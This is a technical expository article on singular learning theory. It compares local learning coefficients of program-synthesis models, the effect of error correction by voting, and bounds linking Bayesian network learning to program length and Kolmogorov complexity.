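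The theorem does not give a lower bound. The smallest local coefficient may belong to a longer program that tolerates misreadings well, or to a noisy code that is not a program at all. A used entry may also contribute less than the maximum to λ. For instance, what the machine writes on a square doesn't matter if the head never returns there. The theorem therefore doesn't justify inferring a short program from a small λ, or a large λ from the lack of a short program.

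Clift and colleagues also use the free energy to suggest why gradient descent often gets stuck when searching for programs. Their "siren minima" are degenerate regions of slightly wrong codes that the posterior favours while data are scarce. The free-energy advantage of such a region cannot exceed λ log n nats. With λ = 4 and 200 examples, the posterior can therefore favour only regions with an excess loss below about 0.11 nats per example. Clift and colleagues think it reasonable to hypothesise that siren minima also trap gradient descent, but their argument applies only to Bayesian sampling.

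### Two small experiments

The main test problem, detectA, is to accept a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. With three symbols (counting the blank) and two states, the space has 30 dimensions. Every solution needs all the symbols and both states, so Theorem 4.1 gives λ ≤ 15, which is no better than the general bound of half the number of parameters. A noisy solution with 14 free directions gives a tighter bound, λ ≤ (30−14)/2 = 8.

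To estimate λ, Clift and colleagues sampled noisy codes from flattened posteriors and measured how fast the average total loss rose with the temperature T = 1/β. They used four data sets of 200 strings for each setting, with 20,000 samples per chain. The strings were at least four letters long, and the maximum length varied:

| Longest string | Estimate around T = log 500 | Estimate around T = log 1000 |
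|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.1 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| 9 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The standard deviations range from 1.0 to 3.5, and the paper claims only rough agreement with theory. The estimates fall as longer strings are allowed, but the true λ cannot fall, because allowing longer strings adds requirements and removes none. The estimates probably reflect the sampler and the small data sets as much as the geometry.

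The other problem, parityCheck, is to accept strings with equally many As and Bs. The machine in the paper crosses out one A and one B at a time, and needs four symbols and six states. The space has 240 dimensions, so a regular model would have λ = 120. The estimates, however, lie between 3.9 and 4.4, about the same as for detectA, although the program is much longer. The experiment does not show whether λ is far below the length bound here or samples based on 100 strings cannot resolve it.

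Waring's thesis develops methods for computing λ algebraically instead of estimating it by sampling. The main theorem shows that, for a class of synthesis problems Waring calls compact, an ideal generated by finitely many polynomials controls the learning process, and the methods compute λ from such an ideal. Waring also orders problems by specificity and represents a program as the limit of increasingly specific problems, where the geometry reflects the growing complexity of the solution. The aim is to describe how two algorithms that compute the same function differ.

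### Patterns of misreading

Murfet and Troiani relate the shape of the loss around a correct program to what goes wrong when the universal machine misreads it. They replace G by the polynomial

H(w) = average over inputs of (probability of a wrong output)².

With smoothing, G and ½H differ by at most constant factors near a solution, so they have the same λ. An error syndrome is a list of all the draws in a run that says which of them are misread and how. Let δᵢ be the probability of misreading a certain entry as a certain wrong value, and let Aᵢ(x) be the number of syndromes in which a single draw goes wrong in this way and the final state on input x is wrong. The second derivatives of H at the program are then

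∂²H/∂δᵢ∂δⱼ = 2 × average over inputs of Aᵢ(x) Aⱼ(x).

The paper's main theorem gives a similar formula for every Taylor coefficient of H. The higher coefficients count syndromes with several misreadings. Suppose a program handles two groups of inputs by separate sets of rules. If i belongs to one set and j to the other, no input makes both counts nonzero, so the mixed derivative is zero. The matrix of second derivatives therefore has a block of zeros where the two sets meet.

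The paper works out these counts for a natural solution to detectA. The machine starts in the reject state and moves right past each B. When it reads an A, it switches to accept and then stays where it is. It runs for two steps on the inputs A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB, each with probability 1/6. The rule for "A in reject" gives accept as the next state, and δ is the probability of misreading this as reject.

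The universal machine uses this entry eight times during the two steps. Six uses compare the new state with the six rules on the tape. Another sets the final state if the rule applies in the second step, and the last carries the old state over if no rule matches. On input BA, the machine reaches the A in the second step, and misreading the draw that sets the final state makes it reject. On input A, no single misreading changes the result. One misreading makes the universal machine match the rule for "A in reject" a second time, but that rule still sets the state to accept, as does the correct rule that it matches next. The count is therefore 1 for BA and 0 for the other inputs, so H = δ²/6 plus higher-order terms. If only this entry is noisy, λ is 1/2.

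Murfet and Troiani repeat the calculation for another solution, which the sampler found in the 2021 experiments and which erases the letters it reads. The counts for this entry are the same, so the two machines have the same geometry in this one direction.

For the natural machine, the paper also checks all 30 kinds of misreading and shows that 24 of them never change the final state on their own, while each of the other six does on at least one input. Four of the six affect the next state, in the rules for reading a blank, an A or a B in the reject state and for reading an A in the accept state. The other two are the wrong moves after reading a B in the reject state.

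These counts bound the LLC from both sides. For the loss to be below ε, each of the six critical probabilities must be below a constant times √ε, so the LLC is at least 6 × ½ = 3. This lower bound depends on the number of critical misreadings rather than the program's length. The other 24 probabilities can cause an error only in combination with another misreading, so they can be as large as about ε^(1/4) and add at most 1/4 each. The LLC is therefore at most 3 + 6 = 9, compared with 15 from the length argument.

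Murfet and Troiani also emphasize that the matrix of second derivatives is invertible only if the counts Aᵢ, as functions of the input, are linearly independent. With six inputs, at most six of the 30 counts can be linearly independent, so the matrix is degenerate here. Elsewhere such degeneracy would lower the LLC, but at a program it may not, because probabilities cannot be negative. Suppose that two entries have the same effect, so that H = (δ₁+δ₂)². If δ₁ and δ₂ could be negative, H would be zero along the line δ₂ = −δ₁, and λ would be 1/2. Because both must be at least zero, the good region, where H ≤ ε, is a triangle with two sides of length √ε and an area of ε/2. So λ is 1, the same as for two entries with unrelated effects.

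### Equal behaviour, unequal coefficients

Murfet and Troiani conclude that algorithms with the same outputs can have different local geometry, and that a Bayesian learner can therefore prefer one to another. The difference is easy to calculate for two very small machines. Their tape symbols are A and the blank, their states are reject and accept, and the only input is A. Each machine starts in reject and must be in reject after two steps.

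A walking machine stays in reject as it moves right onto the blank, and remains in reject there. A switching machine stays on the A, switching to accept in the first step and back to reject in the second. Both machines have a rule that keeps them in accept when they are in accept over a blank.

For the walking machine, the only two entries that matter are the next states for an A in reject and for a blank in reject. If the universal machine reads these correctly, the final state is reject wherever the head goes and whatever it writes, so the LLC is at most 2 × ½ = 1. The switching machine fails if the universal machine misreads the next state in either rule. It also fails if it erases the A or moves left or right in the first step, because it then no longer finds the A it needs to switch back. Each of these five misreadings is enough to make the output wrong, and no others matter, so the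 LLC is exactly 5/2.

The two machines compute the same function on the permitted input, and each uses two rules, so the length argument gives a bound of 4 for both. The LLC is therefore not a function of program length. It also cannot equal any complexity measure defined only on functions, such as the length of the shortest program for a function, because such a measure has the same value for both machines. The global λ is also the same for both, because it depends on the synthesis problem, the universal machine and t, but not on which program the learner has found.

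Both machines give every data set the same probability, so the posterior odds between their neighbourhoods depend on the LLCs. The odds in favour of the walking machine grow at least as fast as n^(3/2), which is about 32,000 for a thousand examples, ignoring the unknown constant. Murfet and Troiani warn that such constants and other lower-order terms may be significant in program synthesis, and they regard the learning coefficient as a starting point for the theory.

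## What the coefficient registers about running time

The walking and switching machines both run for two steps, so speed doesn't explain the difference in their LLCs. Suppose one correct program reaches its final answer after ten steps and another of the same length needs ten thousand. Levin's complexity Kt is about ten bits higher for the slower program, but the free energy has no term for steps of computation. In the noisy-code model, the universal machine simulates every program for the same number t of steps. A program that hasn't reached the correct state by then gives a wrong answer, but reaching that state earlier and staying there gives no advantage.

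Running time affects the coefficient only indirectly. A longer computation usually samples the program's symbols from the noisy code more often, and the loss depends on how often a wrong sample changes the output.

### Many critical readings

Suppose a program reads a bit r times, and a single misreading makes the output wrong. If each reading has a small probability δ of being wrong, the output is wrong with probability about rδ. With the smoothing that Murfet and Troiani added to the model, the excess loss is the square of this probability times a constant, which the calculations below set to one. The excess loss is therefore at most ε when δ is at most √ε/r. The exponent of ε in this bound is 1/2 regardless of r, so the bit adds 1/2 to the LLC however many times the program reads it.

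The factor r affects only the constant term of the free energy, where it adds log r nats. With a million observations, the bit adds about 6.9 nats for r = 1 and 13.8 nats for r = 1,000, and more data do not widen this gap. Each doubling of r therefore adds one bit per critical symbol. Kt also rises by one bit when the running time doubles, but only once for the whole program. If a loop depends on 20 critical bits, running it twice as many times adds 20 bits to the free energy, while steps in which a misreading does no harm add nothing.

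The number of draws can grow much faster than the number of steps. Because Murfet and Troiani require all draws to be independent, their universal machine must recompute the current state for each rule it checks. With six rules, the eight draws of a next-state entry over two steps become at least 48 over three. If a fixed share of these draws were critical, log r would grow in proportion to t, whereas Kt grows only with log t. But the share varies. For the rule "A in reject" in the detectA example, it is one draw in eight on input BA and none on input A.

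### The error-correction lemma

Reading a symbol repeatedly can also lower its contribution to the coefficient, provided the program can recover from an occasional misreading. Murfet proved a bound on this effect in *Simple versus Short* (2024), the online note in which he warned against assuming a link between Bayesian learning and description length.

Take a single bit with misreading probability δ, and let the machine read all other symbols correctly. If it reads the bit r times, a particular sequence of readings with b errors has probability δ^b (1−δ)^(r−b). Let N_b(x) be the number of such sequences that lead to a wrong output on input x. The output is then wrong with probability

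e(x) = Σ N_b(x) δ^b (1−δ)^(r−b),

where the sum runs over b from 0 to r. Murfet calls a program robust to s errors in this bit if every sequence with at most s errors still gives the correct output. On every input, N_b is then zero for all b up to s. Any correct program is robust to zero errors.

The note measures the loss by the squared differences between the actual output probabilities and the correct ones, which are 1 for the right symbol and 0 for all others. The loss expands in powers of δ as h₀ + h₁δ + h₂δ² + ⋯. The program is correct when δ = 0, so h₀ is zero, and h₁ is zero because the derivative of a square is zero wherever the square is zero. For k ≥ 2, Murfet shows that h_k is a weighted sum of the products A_j A_{k−j} for j from 1 to k−1, where A_j is the j-th derivative of an output probability at δ = 0.

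Only sequences with at most j errors contribute to A_j. If the program is robust to s errors, all these sequences give the correct output when j ≤ s, so A_j is zero. When k is at most s+1, both j and k−j are at most s, so every product is zero. The loss therefore begins at order δ^(s+2) or higher, so δ can be as large as a constant times ε^(1/(s+2)). Murfet concludes that the bit adds at most 1/(s+2) to the LLC. Robustness to one error lowers the bound from 1/2 to 1/3.

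Since e is of order δ^(s+1), its square is of order δ^(2s+2), and the bound improves to 1/(2s+2). For a program that tolerates one error, this is 1/4. If some sequence of s+1 errors produces a wrong output on an input that can occur, the contribution is exactly 1/(2s+2), because the counts N_b are never negative and so nothing can cancel the leading term.

The September 2026 revision of *Programs as Singularities* contains the sharper form, for several symbols at once. Murfet and Troiani choose a set of d misreadings that may occur and rule out all others. If a program corrects every combination of up to s of these errors, its LLC in the restricted space is at most

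d / (2(s+1)).

The paper derives this from the Taylor coefficients of the loss, but there is also a direct argument. The output error contains only terms of degree s+1 or more in the misreading probabilities, so the loss stays below ε if each probability is below a constant times ε^(1/(2s+2)). The fraction of the restricted space that such codes fill is of order ε^(d/(2s+2)).

Without smoothing, the excess loss is proportional to e instead of e², and a single bit contributes 1/(s+1). Robustness to one error halves the contribution with or without smoothing.

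### A vote over three runs

Murfet points out that a program can buy error correction with time, by running several times and taking a majority vote. He does not calculate the gain, but the arithmetic is short. Suppose that each run uses the bit once, that a misreading turns the run's yes-or-no answer into the wrong one, and that the vote itself never fails. Three runs give a wrong majority if at least two of them misread the bit, so

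e = 3δ²(1−δ) + δ³ = 3δ² − 2δ³.

The loss now begins with 9δ⁴, and the bit's contribution to the LLC falls from 1/2 to 1/4. With a million observations, ½ log n is 6.9 nats and ¼ log n is 3.5 nats. The vote therefore saves about 3.5 nats at the price of triple the running time. (The factor 3 in the error probability takes back about half a nat.)

Further runs bring smaller gains:

| Runs | Errors tolerated (s) | Murfet's bound, 1/(s+2) | Contribution, 1/(2s+2) | Leading term at n = 10⁶, in nats |
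|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 3 | 1/5 | 1/8 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 4 | 1/6 | 1/10 | 1.4 |

The contribution to the LLC approaches zero, but the contribution to the total description length does not. With a very large number of runs, the majority is almost certainly right when δ is below 1/2 and usually wrong when δ is above 1/2. Half of all values of δ are then acceptable, so restricting δ to that half takes log 2 nats, or one bit. A measure of program length assigns the same amount to the symbol.

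The vote works only because the machine draws a new value in each run. If it drew the bit once and kept the result, all three runs would share any misreading. The program could instead store three copies of the bit, one for each run, with separate misreading probabilities δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃. The output error is then about δ₁δ₂ + δ₁δ₃ + δ₂δ₃, and in the good region all three probabilities are roughly of order ε^(1/4). The volume of this region shrinks like ε^(3/4), so the three copies together add 3/4 to the LLC. A single unprotected bit adds 1/2, and reusing that one bit across the three runs lowers the coefficient.

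### The cost of the voting symbols

A program needs extra symbols to organize the vote, and misreading them can also spoil the output. Suppose the original program has *a* critical bits, all protected by the vote, and the voting procedure adds *b* unprotected critical bits. The original program has an LLC of *a*/2. In the new program, a single run fails with probability about *D*, the sum of the *a* misreading probabilities, and the majority fails with probability about 3*D*². Each protected bit therefore contributes 1/4 and each voting bit 1/2, so the new program's LLC is *a*/4 + *b*/2.

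The vote lowers the LLC only if a > 2b. With ten voting bits, the program needs at least 21 protected bits. If the number of voting bits stays the same, more runs relax the condition to a > (1 + 1/s)b, but the protected bits must always outnumber the voting bits.

The constants in the free energy make the requirement stricter. Integrating over all the misreading probabilities, with a uniform prior and no sampling noise, shows that ten voting bits lower the free energy at a million observations only if they protect about 40 other bits. At 10¹² observations, 28 are enough. An actual Turing machine would also have to keep a clean copy of its input, count the runs and store their answers, which could easily take many more than ten bits. Small programs are therefore unlikely to gain from a vote.

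A program also cannot correct every error. Murfet and Troiani point out that the output in their model is the state after exactly t steps, so if the machine misreads the next state in the last step, no step remains to correct the mistake. Their bound therefore applies only when such misreadings cannot occur, and they do not claim that error correction lowers the LLC in the full space of noisy codes. They say that simple majority voting may be useful if the correction mechanism is protected. John von Neumann proposed repeating each step of a computation and voting on the result, and Ilir Çapuni and Péter Gács later constructed Turing machines that withstand certain kinds of faults.

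A program can tolerate errors without any voting. Most single misreadings of the natural machine for detectA are harmless, partly because the machine never leaves the accept state under normal operation. But two mistakes that are harmless alone can together cause a wrong answer. On input A, this happens if the machine first writes B over the A and then misreads the rule for "B in accept".

### Measures that charge for time

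The effect of a vote on λ differs in sign from its effect on the complexity measures in the first section. Take a program of 100 bits, all of them critical, that runs for 1,000 steps. Suppose that a vote adds ten bits and triples the running time. The figures for the two programs are:

| Measure | Without the vote | With the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Program length in bits | 100 | 110 |
| Kt in bits | 110.0 | 121.6 |
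| Speed prior, −log₂ of the program's weight | 210.0 | 231.6 |
| LLC | 50 | 30 |

The first three measures rank the original program ahead, but a Bayesian learner over noisy codes gives the version with the vote an advantage of 20 log n nats to leading order. For a million observations, the leading term is 276 nats, and including the constants it omits reduces the advantage to about 107 nats. The learner does not favor slow programs in general, because extra steps that don't make the program more robust bring no advantage, and extra critical readings add a penalty of log r nats per symbol.

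Counting running time along with program length is useful for search. Achille and Soatto (2026), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, discuss Levin and Solomonoff's universal solver, which solves problems whose solutions a computer can check. If some program of ℓ bits solves such a problem in T steps, the universal solver needs at most about 2^ℓ × T steps. The logarithm of this bound is ℓ + log₂ T, the quantity that Kt minimizes. For the program with the vote, the bound is 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 times as large as for the original.

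Achille and Soatto argue that in this setting, a solver with no penalty on running time can succeed by brute force without learning anything from past data. Minimizing λ does not rule out brute force either, because a program that tries every possibility can be very short, and the length bound then guarantees a small λ as long as the search finishes within t steps. The fixed t caps running time but adds no penalty for time used below the cap. A network's architecture imposes a similar cap. Bushnaq's *Proof idea* (2025), for instance, sketches Bayesian learning on recurrent networks as Solomonoff induction over programs with bounded length, running time and memory.

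Murfet and Troiani list the fixed number of steps among the limitations of their model. Even if two programs both halt on every permitted input well before step t, a different t could give a different LLC, because the local geometry also depends on runs with misreadings, which may never halt. An argument that the posterior strongly suppresses programs that fail to halt would better justify fixing t, but the paper does not give one.

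### Backup heads

All of these results concern Bayesian learning. In *Simple versus Short*, Murfet writes that nobody knows whether neural network training favours error correction at run time. He offers backup heads in transformers as a possible example. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in a text, and a backup head takes over the work of another head when researchers switch that head off.

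A backup head has its own weights, so it resembles a second copy of a symbol more than a second run. In the noisy-code model, the most favourable case is a pair of copies that fails only if the machine misreads both. The output error is then δ₁δ₂ and the loss is δ₁²δ₂², which is the cross from the first section. The pair therefore has the same λ as one unprotected copy, and only the log log n term lowers the penalty, from 6.9 to 4.3 nats at a million observations. The 4.3 nats does not include any symbols the program needs to detect that the first copy has failed. If networks behave similarly, the existence of backup heads would not show that error correction lowers the LLC.

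Readers and Murfet added other possibilities. One commenter had heard at third hand of a transformer whose sublayers reduce their output when that output is already present in their input. Murfet suggested that an agent trained by reinforcement learning might gain enough control over its environment to correct its own errors, and so manage with a simpler policy. He also listed studies of error correction in natural computing systems, including one by McCourt, Fiete and Chuang, which finds that systems that evolve under noise tend to develop error-correcting codes and modular structure. That finding does not carry over directly to a network in ordinary use, which uses its exact weights, without noise.

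Murfet and Troiani prove their results for Turing machines and report no experiments on networks. No test on trained networks seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. One could build networks that compute the same function with and without a correcting mechanism, compare their estimated LLCs, and see which kind training produces more often. The comparison would have to distinguish the solutions the optimizer tends to find from those on which the Bayesian posterior concentrates, for the reasons the parity example illustrates.

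### The objection about description length

The summary of *Simple versus Short* states that the simplicity bias in Bayesian statistics is more than a bias towards short descriptions. One reader found this confusing and would have said that, for typical models, the bias is well understood as a preference for short descriptions, with important caveats for neural networks. The note later says that the relation is well known for regular models, so the reader asked for a more careful introduction.

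Murfet replied that people should not call regular models typical, especially on a forum where machine learning usually means neural networks. He conceded that his own example might be untypical too, since it involves neither a network nor a standard statistical model, and that it was unclear how far the observation generalizes. He still thought people often make the mistake of carrying intuitions from regular models over to networks "with some caveats". He guessed that the real bias of networks is much more interesting than "something like description length".

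The two-part code that Murfet published with Urdshals and others in 2025 supports the reader more than this reply suggests. The smoothed noisy-code model meets the conditions of the theorem for that code. It has finitely many inputs and outputs, it contains the true distribution, and every output has probability at least μ/2, where μ is the weight that the smoothing gives to a coin toss. So λ log n is a description length here, including the part of λ that depends on robustness.

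The code describes the noisy code, including its misreading probabilities, and not the text of the program. At a million observations, an unprotected bit needs a δ below about 0.001, and specifying that range takes ten bits. With three runs and a vote, a δ below about 0.018 is enough, and specifying that range takes 5.8 bits. The robust program is longer, but its description is shorter because its symbols need less precision.

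## Depth, recurrence and circuit size

A Turing machine applies the same rules at every step, so a longer run doesn't need a longer program. But in a feedforward network, signals pass once through a series of layers, each with its own weights. A recurrent network feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block, so it uses the same weights at every step. A transformer that writes intermediate text and then reads it also reuses its weights.

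In an online sketch in February 2025, Bushnaq conjectured that this difference determines what λ measures. He expected λ to be related to program length in recurrent networks and in transformers that read their own output. He expected it to be closer to circuit size in feedforward networks, meaning the number of elementary operations needed when each one has its own wiring. After discussing this with Murfet, he agreed that program length gives only an upper bound on λ even in the recurrent case, because a network may have a simpler way to compute a function than running a program for it.

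Counting weights shows why the conjecture is plausible. Suppose a computation takes 100 steps and each step needs 20 weights. A feedforward network needs 2,000 weights, while a recurrent network reuses the same 20. If each weight changes the predictions in its own way, so that no combination of small changes cancels out, the LLC is half the number of weights, which is 1,000 for the feedforward network and 10 for the recurrent one. With a million observations, the leading terms are 13,816 and 138 nats.

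The number of steps still affects the recurrent network's constant term, as repeated readings do in the noisy-code model. If the errors caused by a wrong weight add up over 100 steps, the constant term increases by log 100 = 4.6 nats per weight, or 92 nats in total. If every step doubles the error, the increase is about 69 nats per weight and is proportional to the number of steps. The λ log n term is the same in both cases, so λ still doesn't depend on the number of steps.

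### A chain of single weights

The calculation for the feedforward network assumed that every weight has a distinct effect. The simplest deep network violates this assumption completely. It multiplies its input by L weights in turn,

f(x) = w₁w₂⋯w_L x,

where each weight lies between −1 and 1. If the correct prediction is always zero, the excess loss is G = w₁²w₂²⋯w_L², up to a constant factor. This is already a product of powers, so Hironaka's theorem requires no change of coordinates. Every weight has the ratio 1/2, so λ = 1/2, and all L weights reach this minimum at the origin, so m = L. The strip and the cross are the cases L = 1 and L = 2.

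One can also calculate the volume directly. The settings with G ≤ ε fill a fraction

√ε × Σ (½ ln 1/ε)^j / j!

of the parameter space, where j runs from 0 to L−1. The last term dominates for small ε and supplies the power of the logarithm.

If the correct slope is a nonzero number a between −1 and 1, the perfect settings form a smooth surface on which the product equals a. The loss rises quadratically with distance from this surface, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1 at every depth. Depth therefore affects only one of the free energy terms that grow with n, the log log n term, and only when the correct slope is zero.

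That term can be misleading. The table gives the penalty for slope 0 at a million observations, first from the truncated formula ½ log n − (L−1) log log n and then from the full integral, with a uniform prior and no sampling noise:

| Weights in the chain (L) | Truncated formula, in nats | Full integral, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 2.6 |
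| 5 | −3.6 | 1.8 |

The formula is negative for L ≥ 4, which is impossible because no code is shorter on average than that of a sender who knows the true distribution. The error comes from the omitted constant, which contains the logarithm of 2^(L−1) × (L−1)!. This logarithm is 3.9 nats for L = 4 and 19 nats for L = 10. Comparisons between networks of different depths therefore need to include the constant, even though it does not depend on n.

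The true penalty falls with depth because long chains rarely compute anything other than a slope near zero. In a chain of ten weights, about 84 percent of all settings give a slope between −0.001 and 0.001, and other slopes become correspondingly rare. A slope of 1/2 takes about 16 nats more to describe in the chain of ten than with a single weight, and the entire difference is in the constant term.

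If the chain reuses one weight, it becomes a small recurrent network, f(x) = w^L x. For a nonzero slope within its range, λ is again 1/2. For slope 0, the excess loss is w^(2L), so λ = 1/(2L) and m = 1. With ten steps, λ is 1/20, and the penalty at a million observations is about 0.7 nats. The network has one weight regardless of the number of steps, but λ falls as that number rises, so reusing weights doesn't make λ equal to program length.

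### Deep linear networks

Replacing the single weights by matrices gives the deep linear networks on which Lau and colleagues tested their estimator. Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe calculated the learning coefficient for two matrices in 2005, and Aoyagi later extended the result to any number of layers. Her general formula depends on the widths of the layers and on the rank of the true matrix. If every layer has width 100, it gives:

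| Matrices | Weights | λ if the truth is zero | λ if the truth has full rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 3,750 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 2,750 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 2,525 | 5,000 |

When the true function is zero, λ stays at 2,525 beyond 100 matrices, and each further matrix raises the multiplicity m by 100. In the single-weight chain, which has width 1, λ is likewise constant, but from the start, and each weight adds one to m.

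These are global coefficients. The low values for the zero truth belong to the most degenerate solutions, and other solutions that compute the same function can have an LLC of 5,000.

The linear network's weight matrices multiply to a single matrix with 10,000 entries, however many layers there are, so λ cannot exceed 5,000. Extra linear layers add weights but no new functions. Depth can raise λ only if each layer computes something that adjacent layers cannot undo or absorb, which requires nonlinear units. Exact coefficients for linear networks therefore provide little evidence about whether λ grows with circuit size.

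### Layers with nothing to do

A deep network may also have more layers than a function needs. For λ to behave like circuit size rather than the number of layers, the unused layers must add little to λ.

In a plain feedforward network, an unused layer must still pass its input on. Suppose a layer has 100 rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Its signals come from another such layer, so they are never negative. The layer copies them if each unit has weight 1 for its own signal and weight 0 for the other 99. Small positive changes to these zero weights lose no information, because the layer remains linear and the next layer can undo the change. A small negative change can push a unit's input below zero, and the unit then outputs zero, which loses information that the next layer cannot recover.

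About half the range near zero is thus available for each of the 9,900 off-diagonal weights. This costs one bit per weight, or 9,900 bits in total, but the number does not grow with n. The layer adds nothing to λ. (ReLU networks violate the requirement that G be analytic, but one can still calculate the volume directly.)

A residual network makes it easier to skip a layer. Each block of layers adds its output to its input, so an unused block only has to output zero. A ReLU unit with a sufficiently negative bias always outputs zero, and its outgoing weights can then take any value. For a unit with one input between 0 and 1, and a weight and a bias that each range from −1 to 1, three eighths of all settings have this effect, so leaving the unit unused adds 1.4 bits to the description length. With ten such inputs, the fraction falls to about one percent and the addition rises to 6.6 bits, again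 with no change in λ.

Units with smooth activation functions are harder to switch off. If a unit computes v·tanh(ux), its output is zero for every x only if u or v is zero. For a single unit, this set of parameters is the cross, with λ = 1/2 and m = 2, so the description length needed to switch the unit off grows with n.

### Induction over bounded programs

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, proves some of the inequalities that the February sketch needs, among them the out-of-distribution bound mentioned earlier.

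He starts with a version of Solomonoff induction that a computer could run in principle. The learner predicts yes-or-no labels from inputs. Its hypotheses are all the bit strings of a fixed length, which a universal machine runs as programs that output probabilities. The machine has limited memory and stops after a fixed number of steps. Every string gets the same prior weight.

Short programs still have an advantage, because the machine ignores whatever follows them. If the strings are 1,000 bits long, a 100-bit program can be completed in 2⁹⁰⁰ ways, so it has 2^(−100) of the prior. By the argument for mixtures in the first section, the learner's total expected loss exceeds the program's by at most 100 bits, however many labels it predicts. Any program that fits within the limits gives a similar bound, equal to its own length in bits, whether or not it describes how the data arise.

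The choice of machine matters slightly more than in the unbounded theory. One machine can simulate another with a fixed number of extra bits, but the simulation may need more memory by a constant factor, and t steps become about t log t. Bushnaq therefore compares the machines only when the simulating machine is allowed more time and memory. His guarantee also holds only if some efficient program predicts the data reasonably well. He says he does not know why such programs exist for so many real problems.

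### A bound at finite tolerance

For networks, the corresponding quantity is a volume. Take a uniform prior over a cube W of weights and choose a setting w* as the standard of comparison. Let τ be a tolerance in bits, and let A(τ) be the set of weights whose log-probabilities differ from those of w* by at most τ for every possible input and label. Define

B(w*, τ) = log₂(Vol(W) / Vol(A(τ))).

Bushnaq proves that, after n labels, the Bayesian learner's total expected loss exceeds that of w* by at most

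B(w*, τ) + nτ bits.

The proof applies the argument for mixtures to a region of weights instead of a single program. The region A(τ) has prior weight 2^(−B), and every weight setting in it assigns the labels at least 2^(−nτ) times the probability that w* does.

The bound does not require the inputs to be independent or to come from the training distribution. It still holds, for example, if a network trained on outdoor photographs of animals is later given indoor ones. However, A(τ) must control the predictions on every input that could occur. If we can rule out some inputs, such as images above a certain brightness, A(τ) may be larger and the bound tighter. The bound holds for every n and every τ, whereas Watanabe's expansion applies to large n and ties the tolerance to 1/n.

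Bushnaq asks whether B grows like a coefficient times log₂(1/τ) as τ shrinks, and whether SGLD sampling could estimate that coefficient. B does grow this way in a simple case where there are finitely many inputs, all of them occur in training, w* gives the true probabilities, and every probability in the model exceeds some positive constant. The excess loss G is then between two constant multiples of the square of the largest difference in log-probability. A tolerance of τ on log-probabilities therefore corresponds to a tolerance of order τ² on G, so the volume shrinks like τ^(2λ), up to logarithmic factors, and each halving of τ adds 2λ bits to B.

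With τ of order 1/n, the bound therefore grows like 2λ log₂ n, twice the redundancy in Watanabe's expansion. For a million tosses of a fair coin, with a uniform prior on the probability of heads, the best τ gives a bound of 21.4 bits, whereas the mixture's expected redundancy is 8.9 bits. The bound is loose because it counts every deviation in log-probability as a loss, even though deviations in the two directions mostly cancel when w* is correct. If we know that w* gives the true probabilities, we can require only that the expected loss on each input be within τ of its minimum, and the factor of two disappears.

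### Two conjectures about priors

The two bounds have the same form, with a program's length in one and B in the other. This does not show that the two learners favour the same functions. Bushnaq states what would be needed as two conjectures, one for each direction:

1. The bounded program learner does about as well as any network setting w*. Its total loss exceeds that of w* by at most B(w*, τ), plus the bits needed to describe the architecture to the machine, plus an error per label for the tolerance and for rounding the weights.
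2. The Bayesian network learner does about as well as any program within the limits. Its excess is at most the length of the program, plus the bits needed to build the universal machine inside the network, plus nτ.

If both conjectures were true, moving from programs to networks would be little worse than changing the programming language. He guesses that something like the first holds, because a machine with enough time can simulate a network to any precision.

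He thinks the second is false for architectures in general. His definition of a network covers any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and a polynomial cannot simulate a universal machine. Recurrent networks and transformers that write out intermediate steps can simulate one, within limits on memory and time, and he originally thought this would be enough, before he tried to prove it.

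The February sketch contains an early form of the construction. A few transformer blocks simulate the universal machine, and the remaining blocks store its program. A shorter program leaves more weights unused, so it should occupy more of the parameter space. No one has to put program length into the prior by hand. Bushnaq's bound for this construction allows 9/2 + (5/2)d weights per bit of program, where d is here the width of the vectors passed from block to block. With a width of 1,000, that is about 2,500 weights per bit. A program of 1,000 bits then comes to about 2.5 million weights, or 40 million bits at 16 bits per weight, not counting the simulator.

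For real-valued weights and large n, he expected ½ log n to replace the number of bits per weight. The program in the example would then add about 1.25 million to an upper bound on λ. This bound is a weaker counterpart for networks of the program-length bound in the noisy-code model. Murfet raised a separate objection about the orders in n at which program length and λ appear. In December 2025, Bushnaq added a note that the sketch contained many mistakes and that a finished post had superseded it, so these figures only illustrate the difficulty.

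The discussion below *From SLT to AIT* explains where the proof for transformers was stuck in September 2025. Bushnaq stored each bit of program code in one ReLU. If the program is short, many of these units are unused, and a very negative bias keeps them silent. Their other weights can then vary widely, but not over all of W, because large incoming weights would overcome the bias and switch the unit on. The second conjecture requires these weights to be free to vary over all of W. Otherwise each unused unit adds a few bits, like the silent units in the residual network, and the program's length appears in the bound with a factor greater than one.

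This obstacle is less serious for λ itself, because the silent units only restrict the weights to a fixed share of their range, which affects the constant term but not the exponent. Bushnaq had not tried the construction for recurrent networks. He also noted that a real-valued weight can hold any number of program bits, in which case λ could be far below the program's length.

### Small weights in looped networks

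A related result uses the size of the weights instead of volume. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) studies transformers that apply the same block repeatedly and can extend their working memory. Each weight is a multiple of a fixed step size and cannot exceed a fixed maximum. Musat measures each weight's size in steps, raises it to some power p ≥ 1, and adds up the results. For functions of growing complexity K, the smallest possible total is asymptotically K / log₂ K.

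K is divided by log₂ K because each nonzero weight carries information through its position. Naming one position among many takes about log₂ K bits, so a program of K bits needs about K / log₂ K nonzero weights. The proof stores the program in a square table of weights, almost all of them zero, and adds a small circuit to read it. For a million bits, the asymptotic formula gives about 50,000 nonzero weights, but the explicit table in the proof uses about 375,000 among 6.3 million entries, so the formula is a poor estimate at this size.

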